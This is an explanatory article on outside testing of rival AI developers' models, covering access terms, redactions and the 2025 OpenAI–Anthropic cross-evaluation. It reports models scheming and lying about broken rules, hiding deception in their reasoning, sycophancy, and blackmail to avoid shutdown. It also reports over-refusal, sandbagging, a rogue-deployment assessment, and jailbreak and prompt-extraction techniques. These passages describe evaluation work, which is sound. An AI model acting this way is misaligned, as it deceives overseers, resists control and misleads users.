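# Shared testing of rival AI developers' models and the incentives it creates

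## What shared testing of rival AI models is

In shared testing, the same outside party tests AI models from competing developers, or the developers test each other's models. Most of these companies are frontier developers, which build models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers, staff and investors, but since 2024 they have also, to differing degrees, let some of the same outsiders examine their models, often before public release. Nearly all of this testing is voluntary, so a developer can consider how a test will affect its standing before agreeing to take part. The incentives around a test therefore matter about as much as its design.

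### Tests of capability and tests of behaviour

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A well-documented early case is OpenAI's o1, which the American and British governments' testing institutes examined before its release in December 2024. The American institute is part of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists three techniques. Testers asked the model questions, usually had a second model grade the answers, and then had a person check them. They also gave it agent tasks, in which it used software tools in a virtual environment until it succeeded or reached its step limit. Finally, scientists watched the model work and judged its strengths and limits themselves.

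Each score from that exercise describes one version of a model on a particular set of tasks with particular tools. The American institute used 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges, of which o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best older model tested. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On those at "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36%, compared with 46% for the best comparison model. NIST cautioned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using tools and formatting its output, which the testers partly fixed with extra software.

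All of these were tests of capability, which measure the most a model can do, so the tester wants it to try hard. A test of behaviour measures what a model does of its own accord, such as whether it deceives its user, cheats on a task or tries to evade its overseers. A capability test understates a model's ability if the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. If a model recognises a test of behaviour and behaves well only while it lasts, the result makes the model look better behaved than it is.

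Some assessments need both. In early 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined whether the AI agents that developers use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* divides the evidence into means (whether the agents could do it), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would fail to stop them). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

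A high score also means different things in the two kinds of test. Nobody wants to buy a model that scores high on deception, but a model that is very good at finding software flaws appeals to customers who want a better programmer, even as it worries people concerned with misuse. Much of the discussion of incentives below depends on this difference.

### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

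Frontier developers routinely evaluate their own models, but the company picks the tests, decides how hard to push the model, and has a product launch that depends on the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessors as a protection against blind spots and "self-confirmation". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a different reason for outside evaluation. The company will not publish safety evidence that could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to see that evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

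Time pressure is another reason. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a large repository of open-source AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises New York Times reporting that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the break-in, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. This is a second-hand account of the newspaper's reading of company emails, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it describes the kind of failure that outsiders worry about.

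Shared testing also lets people compare models. If two companies each publish a score from a test of their own design, nobody can tell from those scores which model is safer. A common tester can run both models on the same tasks, as the two institutes did with o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Outside testing cannot fully replace internal testing. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in order to estimate the worst case. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to do this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results, and it changed the procedure after their comments.

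### Five forms of shared testing

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, the only time rival developers have done so on a notable scale. Governments have tested models for longer and more regularly, mainly through the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Public leaderboards rank models by their scores on a fixed set of tasks or by users' votes.

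Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic gave a METR team such access in October 2026. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The arrangement is shared because METR now works inside two competing developers.

The remaining form exists only as a plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported on the body, which the three companies tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Its working group is still debating whether SAFA should test models itself, according to 李's summary of that report for Chinese readers, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

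| Form | Who runs the test | Who sees the results | Is taking part voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals testing each other | Each developer, on the other's models | Both developers; the public sees what they publish | Yes |
| Government institutes | Government staff, at times with experts from other agencies | The institute and the developer; the public sees a selection | Yes, in the US and Britain |
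| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors working inside the developer | The assessors and the developer; the public sees a report, sometimes with redactions | Yes |
| Public leaderboards | The leaderboard's operator, sometimes through users' votes | Everyone | Before release, yes; afterwards an operator can usually test a model without asking |
| Industry standards body (SAFA, planned) | Undecided | Undecided | Membership rules undecided |

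Once a model is public, others can test it without its developer's consent, but they see only what any user could see. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did twelve of them in partnership with the developer, which was OpenAI or Anthropic each time. It did the other three with no company involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

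### One model's path from submission to published result

Suppose that a developer has nearly finished a model, M, and wants to release it in two months.

A developer must decide whether to submit its model M for testing, and to whom. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, but the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). A developer that joins can sometimes withdraw later. METR let each company in its 2026 pilot leave without public notice at any point before the company approved the use of its non-public information. The published report names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

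The developer also has to choose which version of M to send. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training, and the last may differ a good deal from the one testers receive. Testing an unfinished version can make M look weaker than it is, as may have happened with o1. The developer can also send M with or without its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit harmful use. Testers who want to know what a malicious user could do with M need the version without safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

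The same decision includes when to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is already using the model internally. Its main example, the Hugging Face break-in, is strong because the behaviour arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually looked.

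The developer then decides what else the testers may see. With the least access, they can send M questions and read its answers. With more access, they can read its chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, which may show signs of sandbagging. With the most access, they can study internal documents and interview staff. Companies differ over what "employee-like" access includes. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

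How much of the testers' findings reaches the public depends on terms that they and the developer agreed beforehand. In the sample contracts that OpenAI published in 2025, assessors had to obtain the company's written approval before publishing. METR's 2026 pilot gave companies no veto over the joint report, although they could remove their own confidential information. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much such removals can leave out. METR shared its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Testers also withhold findings themselves, as UK AISI did with its biology findings on o1.

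If the result is bad, the developer can delay M, add safeguards and ask for another test, dispute the method, or release M as planned. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings on o1 before the release, and OpenAI could decide how to respond. Where the terms allow a late exit, a developer can also withdraw after seeing how the testing is going, so joining is much less of a commitment than it looks.

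### What shared testing might do to competition

The hope is that shared testing could lead to a safety race, in which developers try to be measurably safer than their rivals. This requires someone to publish results that customers, investors or regulators can compare, and it requires those people to act on them. Shared testing does not guarantee that such results will be published. In its 2026 pilot, METR applied one method to four competitors but took care not to encourage prominent comparisons between them, partly because its work relies on good relations with the companies.

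Shared testing can fail through selective participation, where a developer joins a common test only when it expects to do well and otherwise stays away or withdraws. The published results then overstate how well the industry as a whole performs. Selective reporting has a similar effect within a single company, when it runs several tests or tests several versions of a model and publishes only the favourable results.

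Developers may also game tests, which means raising a model's score without improving the quality the test is meant to measure. The simplest method is to train the model on the test questions. Testers guard against this with held-out tests, whose questions they keep from developers. The British test of o1, for example, included 32 private challenges.

A fourth possibility is that even when everyone behaves well, an honest and accurate result can speed up the capability race, the competition to be first with a more capable model. That race rewards developers for cutting the time they spend on safety. If a trusted tester reports that M can do a week of research unaided, rival developers learn that this is achievable and that they are behind. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its redactions in November, which it described to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could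 accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders cannot check how much of the missing evidence fits that description, and a company with something embarrassing to hide could offer the same explanation. The worry is still reasonable, but withholding evidence to avoid speeding up the race conflicts with the public's interest in seeing it.

### Chronology, August 2024 to December 2026

- 29 August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
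- 18 December 2024: The American and British institutes publish their joint evaluation of o1.
- August 2025: OpenAI and Anthropic publish the results of testing each other's models.
- 19 November 2025: OpenAI publishes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and puts its completed evaluations at more than 40.
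- May 2026: METR publishes the report on its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.
- 24 September 2026: The Information reports the plan for SAFA.
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign a White House accord that includes independent audits; Duball notes that nobody announced a means of enforcing it.
- 15 October 2026: Anthropic announces employee-like access for METR.
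- 5 November 2026: METR publishes its partly redacted assessment of Anthropic.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI announces its four embedded assessors.
- 3 December 2026: The White House publishes a promise by the accord's six signatories to hire external auditors by 31 December, with no date by which the auditors must finish, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

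## What developers hand over and what testers may publish

Before a test begins, the developer and the tester agree on what the tester will see and what it may publish. Developers that give more access often control publication more tightly, because they have more information to protect. Several of the 2026 agreements fit this pattern.

### Terms of access

The developer first chooses which version of the model to share. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it gave testers both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of o3, a model it released in 2025. The recipients included the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs. An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but they need the launch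 candidate to see what customers will get.

Even an exact copy of the final model does not give testers everything they need to assess its risks. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. A tester with only the model cannot tell whether anyone would notice if the model misbehaved inside the company.

Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to see what an attacker could do with it, and the protected version to see how well the safeguards hold. If a developer supplies only the protected version, testers cannot tell a harmless model from a dangerous one behind a good filter.

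Testers need time to get a model to show its full ability. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports METR's complaint that it had less time with o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, than with o1. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A short test therefore favours the developer when a low score is the reassuring result. Later arrangements have allowed more time and are less closely tied to a launch date. For example, METR's first assessment inside Anthropic took eleven weeks.

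Testers also negotiate over how much of a model's reasoning and training they can see. In its early 2026 pilot, METR received raw chains of thought from the most capable internal models of all four participants. Training records are more sensitive, and few outsiders saw them before the embedded programmes of late 2026. Testers can use these records to check whether a developer rewarded bad behaviour they find in the finished model, which they cannot determine by questioning the model.

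The last of these terms is the location of the work. Embedded evaluators generally use the developer's premises and computers, which makes leaks less likely but could also let the developer see the tester's questions. Google DeepMind is trying a technical solution to this problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot of tests on proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments. A double-blind test lets the developer keep its model's parameters private from the tester, who can likewise keep the questions private from the developer. This method suits a fixed set of questions better than an investigation in which evaluators read documents and interview staff.

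### What the American and British institutes receive and publish

The American agreements began with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. They covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. NIST attributes the renegotiation to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan, but its announcement does not specify which clauses changed.

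The current agreements also allow CAISI to test models in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Classified work presumably lets testers use questions too dangerous to show to a company's ordinary staff. It also makes detailed publication unlikely.

The public learns little from most of this work. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, but the announcement names neither the models nor the findings. The government has also been secretive about the standard it applies. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a confidential framework for deciding which frontier models companies may release. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the records and sued for them, and the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus, a prominent critic of the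 AI industry, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Whatever part CAISI plays in that framework, outsiders need to read the standard to know what a pass means.

Private results can still be useful. The developer learns what to fix, and NIST lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements. Officials also learn how capable the models are and how the country stands in international competition, another purpose on NIST's list. But customers and investors learn almost nothing, so confidential tests do little to start a safety race.

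UK AISI has had broadly similar access, and it received the same early and final versions of o3 as the American institute. It published its cybersecurity scores for o1 but not its biology findings. There is a good case for withholding the latter, since a detailed account of how a model helps with dangerous biology could itself be dangerous. But readers have to take the institute's word that what it withheld is no worse than what it published.

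### What embedded evaluators receive

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise, but the two companies have since interpreted their promises very differently.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk teams. It encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment. Сизов (2026) reports these terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quoting the company at length.

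The first assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, so METR started before Amodei made his promise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held some fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

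METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The fact that METR could publish this disagreement is better evidence of its independence than any clause in the contract.

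OpenAI's arrangements are narrower, and each assessor has a separate task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's own description. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Task and access | Publication |
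|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices; internal tools, data and staff | No veto; Anthropic can redact information in categories agreed beforehand |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls; six people for four months, with selected checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
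| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour; checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks with a handful of models, raw chains of thought and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that it uses only internally |
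| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire publishes some as the work proceeds |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but thought that the programme fell short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

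Under the narrower terms, a tester with a defined task and the records needed for it may produce a clearer answer than a team with broad permission to investigate. Apollo, for instance, will assess specific claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. But OpenAI has approved the scope of each investigation, and a serious problem may fall outside all of them.

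Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges is right about the formal position, because a bank cannot send its examiners home after an unwelcome report. But Anthropic promised the access publicly, so withdrawing it would damage its reputation. How much damage it would do depends on whether anyone else can require the company to let evaluators back in, and at present nobody can.

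### The dispute over vetoes, redactions and delays

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But both companies then privately sought considerable control over publication, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

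*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its work, since established partners choose their own methods and decide what to publish. With firms that are new to its models, Anthropic keeps a right to review and approve reports until they have more experience. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports and said its cuts were usually limited to secret details.

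This account of the negotiation is anonymous and deserves some caution, but it is consistent with Anthropic's announcement a week later, in which the company gave up any veto over METR's reports but kept the power to redact them. Anthropic's reply to Reuters also shows that the company did not apply Amodei's principle to every evaluator, because a right to approve a report is a form of editorial control.

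Giving up the veto matters less if a company can still redact the evidence. Anthropic's categories for redaction include customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what the company removed.

The extent of such cuts seems to depend on the subject. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and counted five redactions. It judged that publishing any of the redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving public understanding. In November, when the subject was the speed of Anthropic's own research, the company removed far more. Competitors want to know how a rival speeds up its research, so one would expect the heaviest cuts on this subject. It is also one of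 the subjects on which the public most needs evidence.

METR reported that much of the evidence removed in the November cuts had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to put it together. This makes the cuts particularly awkward, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

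On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied by letter a week later and declined to provide the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic does let another part of the British state, UK AISI, test its models, and White praised that partnership in the same letter.

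Developers can also exert milder control by delaying publication. In its pilot with four companies, METR sent them a draft one week before publication, as notice and not for approval. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay makes sense when testers find a way around a model's safeguards, because attackers could use it as soon as they read about it. It makes less sense for evidence that a model deceives its overseers, since publishing that evidence gives attackers little help and a delay could keep the finding from readers until after the model's release.

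Transluce accepted the most consequential restriction at OpenAI. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the complete findings. But the public report will have to leave out internal use, where Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise.

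Even when developers have no veto, testers may soften a report themselves. METR acknowledged that, to protect its relations with the companies in its pilot, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Any careful author might do the same, but METR might have been less strict with a flattering claim.

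### The problem of a tester shared by rivals

An evaluator who works inside one developer learns things that would be valuable to its competitors, and Reuters' sources said the companies feared that embedded staff could carry these secrets to rivals. One source described two remedies under discussion: having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

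The fear is reasonable because an evaluator can pass on something valuable without copying a file. Just knowing that a training method worked can save a competitor months of failed experiments, and even a scrupulous evaluator may struggle to forget this when advising the next company. An observer from the developer would do little to prevent this kind of leak, and would make it harder for employees to speak openly.

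A ban on simultaneous work would address the fear more directly, but its drawbacks would depend on whom it covered. If it covered only individuals, METR could keep separate teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, using the same methods, with an information barrier between them. If it covered whole organisations, METR would have to choose between the two companies. Each developer would then have its own evaluators, and the public would lose much of the benefit of shared testing.

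METR's work at Anthropic suggests how large that loss could be. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In the main analysis, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If one evaluator reported 1.1 for Anthropic and another reported 2.9 for OpenAI, the entire gap could come from their methods, and readers could not tell whether it did.

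Data from competitors also helped METR interpret its own result. When it included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An evaluator who looked only at Anthropic's models might not have noticed the difference.

So far the public has received only part of this benefit, because in its four-company pilot METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A common tester can still apply what it learns at one developer to the next, for example by checking whether a weakness in one company's monitoring exists elsewhere. OpenAI's rules for assessors include cooling-off periods, a compromise that puts time between an individual's jobs while letting the organisation build up experience, though this would not satisfy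 a company that distrusts the organisation itself.

### What employees may tell evaluators

Evaluators cannot learn everything from documents and model tests, and in conversation staff can point them to things they did not know to ask about. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raised the question of how freely staff can talk to evaluators.

According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to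 how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, according to NPR. Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee whose job is to inform an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share or how. The public evidence does not settle whether that happened. Either way, other employees are safest saying little unless they know exactly what they may say.

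OpenAI's November terms give employees clearer rules and closer supervision. Apollo can talk to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo also cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects readers from gossip and honest mistakes. It gives much less protection to an employee with unwelcome information, who may have to come to the company's attention before the evaluator can hear it. Anthropic's policy of encouraging staff to treat METR's team as colleagues suits that employee better, provided managers respect it when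 the information is embarrassing.

### Access and evidence

The negotiations of 2026 have mostly concerned how much evaluators can see. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, instead addresses how to ensure that this access produces useful results. An evaluator may read every document a developer has and still be unable to show that a model is safe if nobody has agreed on what evidence would show this.

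Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that the field has no settled way yet to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks don't resolve this, because training may have taught the model to do well on them. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's new access that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

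*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) proposes reading safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. At Anthropic, METR measured growth in a benchmark index. This supports its claim that the company's models were improving faster than before, though with a wide margin of error. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. The index cannot establish the cause of the acceleration. To assess that, readers would need to see the rest of METR's evidence, including what Anthropic redacted.

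## The 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on models that the other was already selling. They gave each other much less access than the embedded evaluators of 2026 have, who work with internal records and, in some cases, unreleased models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company also tested its own models for comparison, and both published their results on 27 August.

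All six models are now old. 钛媒体's *OpenAI、Anthropic同日模型大战，“是兄弟就砍一刀”* reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, and by then METR's list of evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* included Claude Opus 5.5. The 2025 scores are therefore out of date, but comparing rivals' models is still difficult for the same reasons.

### How the tests worked

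OpenAI (2025) accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, the connection that customers' software uses. It usually left reasoning on, so that the models worked through a problem before answering. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

Anthropic relied more on automated investigation, according to an outside summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Agents built on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations in unusual settings. Another agent explored each model freely, in 50 investigations of about 100 turns each. Researchers also wrote fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or deny medical care.

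Both companies wanted to find out what a model might try under pressure. Neither was estimating how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

### Instruction hierarchy and jailbreaks

An instruction hierarchy is the order in which a model should obey conflicting instructions, with its built-in rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. In one of OpenAI's tests, the developer's instructions contained a password and the user tried to trick the model into revealing it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. On a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini.

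OpenAI also tested whether a user could persuade a model over several turns to ignore the developer's instructions. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 and much better than the rest. But Claude had an easier time because OpenAI's testers had found these prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models and replayed them to Claude unchanged. The scoring was also too rigid in places. When the instructions were to speak only in poems and a user described a friend's severe allergic reaction, every model gave medical advice in plain prose. The test counted this as a failure, though OpenAI considered it the right behaviour.

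A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into producing something it should refuse. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions, disguised each in roughly 20 ways, and scored the models on how well they resisted the most harmful tenth of the attempts. The reasoning models generally resisted well, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, but after rereading many of the errors, OpenAI's staff concluded that the automatic grader had caused most of that gap. In one case, a landlord who despised babies, old people and people with disabilities asked what to tell prospective tenants. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria that apply equally to every applicant, and the grader marked this as a successful jailbreak. Claude's one real weakness was that it was easier to fool by rephrasing a harmful request as a question about the past.

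In a further test, the models had to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving answers. Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. The most effective attack, which worked on all but one of the models, was a calm request from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", a separate layer of instructions, and with it o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left these scores out of the main comparison. This made the comparison more equal, but it excluded a protection that OpenAI's customers could use.

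### Hallucination and refusal

OpenAI tested how often the models hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. It asked them questions about real people and short factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA, and they could not search the web. The Claude models made few false statements but refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made more errors.

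Whether the Claude models' refusals look safe or unhelpful depends on the scoring. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* gives o3 an accuracy of 0.49 and a hallucination rate of 0.51 on SimpleQA, so it answered nearly every question. In the joint exercise, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers on this benchmark. Suppose a Claude model refused 70 out of 100 questions, the top of the range OpenAI reported, and answered the other 30 as reliably as o3.

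| Out of 100 questions | o3 | Claude model refusing 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 49 | about 15 |
| Wrong | 51 | about 15 |
| Refused | 0 | 70 |
| Share of attempted answers that are right | 49% | 49% |

o3 gave more than three times as many right answers as Claude but also more than three times as many wrong ones, so the two were equally reliable when they did answer. Claude therefore looks safer if they are judged by hallucination rate, and o3 looks more useful if they are judged by accuracy. A scorer could combine the two measures by giving one point for a right answer and subtracting a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of half a point, o3 wins by about 24 to 7. With a penalty of two points, Claude wins with about −16 to o3's −53. The right penalty depends on the use, because wrong answers do more harm in some settings, such as hospitals, than in others.

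A model can have a lower hallucination rate than another even if its answers are less reliable. On music questions, Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the time and got a quarter of its attempted answers right, while Opus 4 refused 62% of the time and got half right. Out of 100 questions, Sonnet would make about 14 errors and Opus about 19, which gives Sonnet the lower hallucination rate.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's models also refused too often, though on a different kind of question. In Anthropic's tests of extreme edge cases, o3 refused inappropriately about 4% of the time and Sonnet 4 less than 1%. *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, published by heise, notes that o3 was also the model least willing to help with misuse, so some of its good score on misuse may have come from the same caution.

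### Scheming, sycophancy and cooperation with misuse

OpenAI and Apollo Research had built 13 scenarios to see whether a model would break a rule or sabotage its task, and then lie about it. In one, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that using it would produce a much better result. In another, it could claim to have finished an impossible programming task. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and averaged the rates of scheming. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off, and o4-mini did about as badly. Overall, the two companies' models schemed at almost the same rate.

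The models' written reasoning differed more. o3 was typically explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with deception even as it deceived. A person monitoring the reasoning would have found o3 easier to catch. Some models also concluded that they were in a test, which weakens these results.

Anthropic tested for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. Every model showed some, and in the worst cases they endorsed the delusions of simulated users who seemed paranoid. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often, usually after initial resistance. All the models would also attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if the scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

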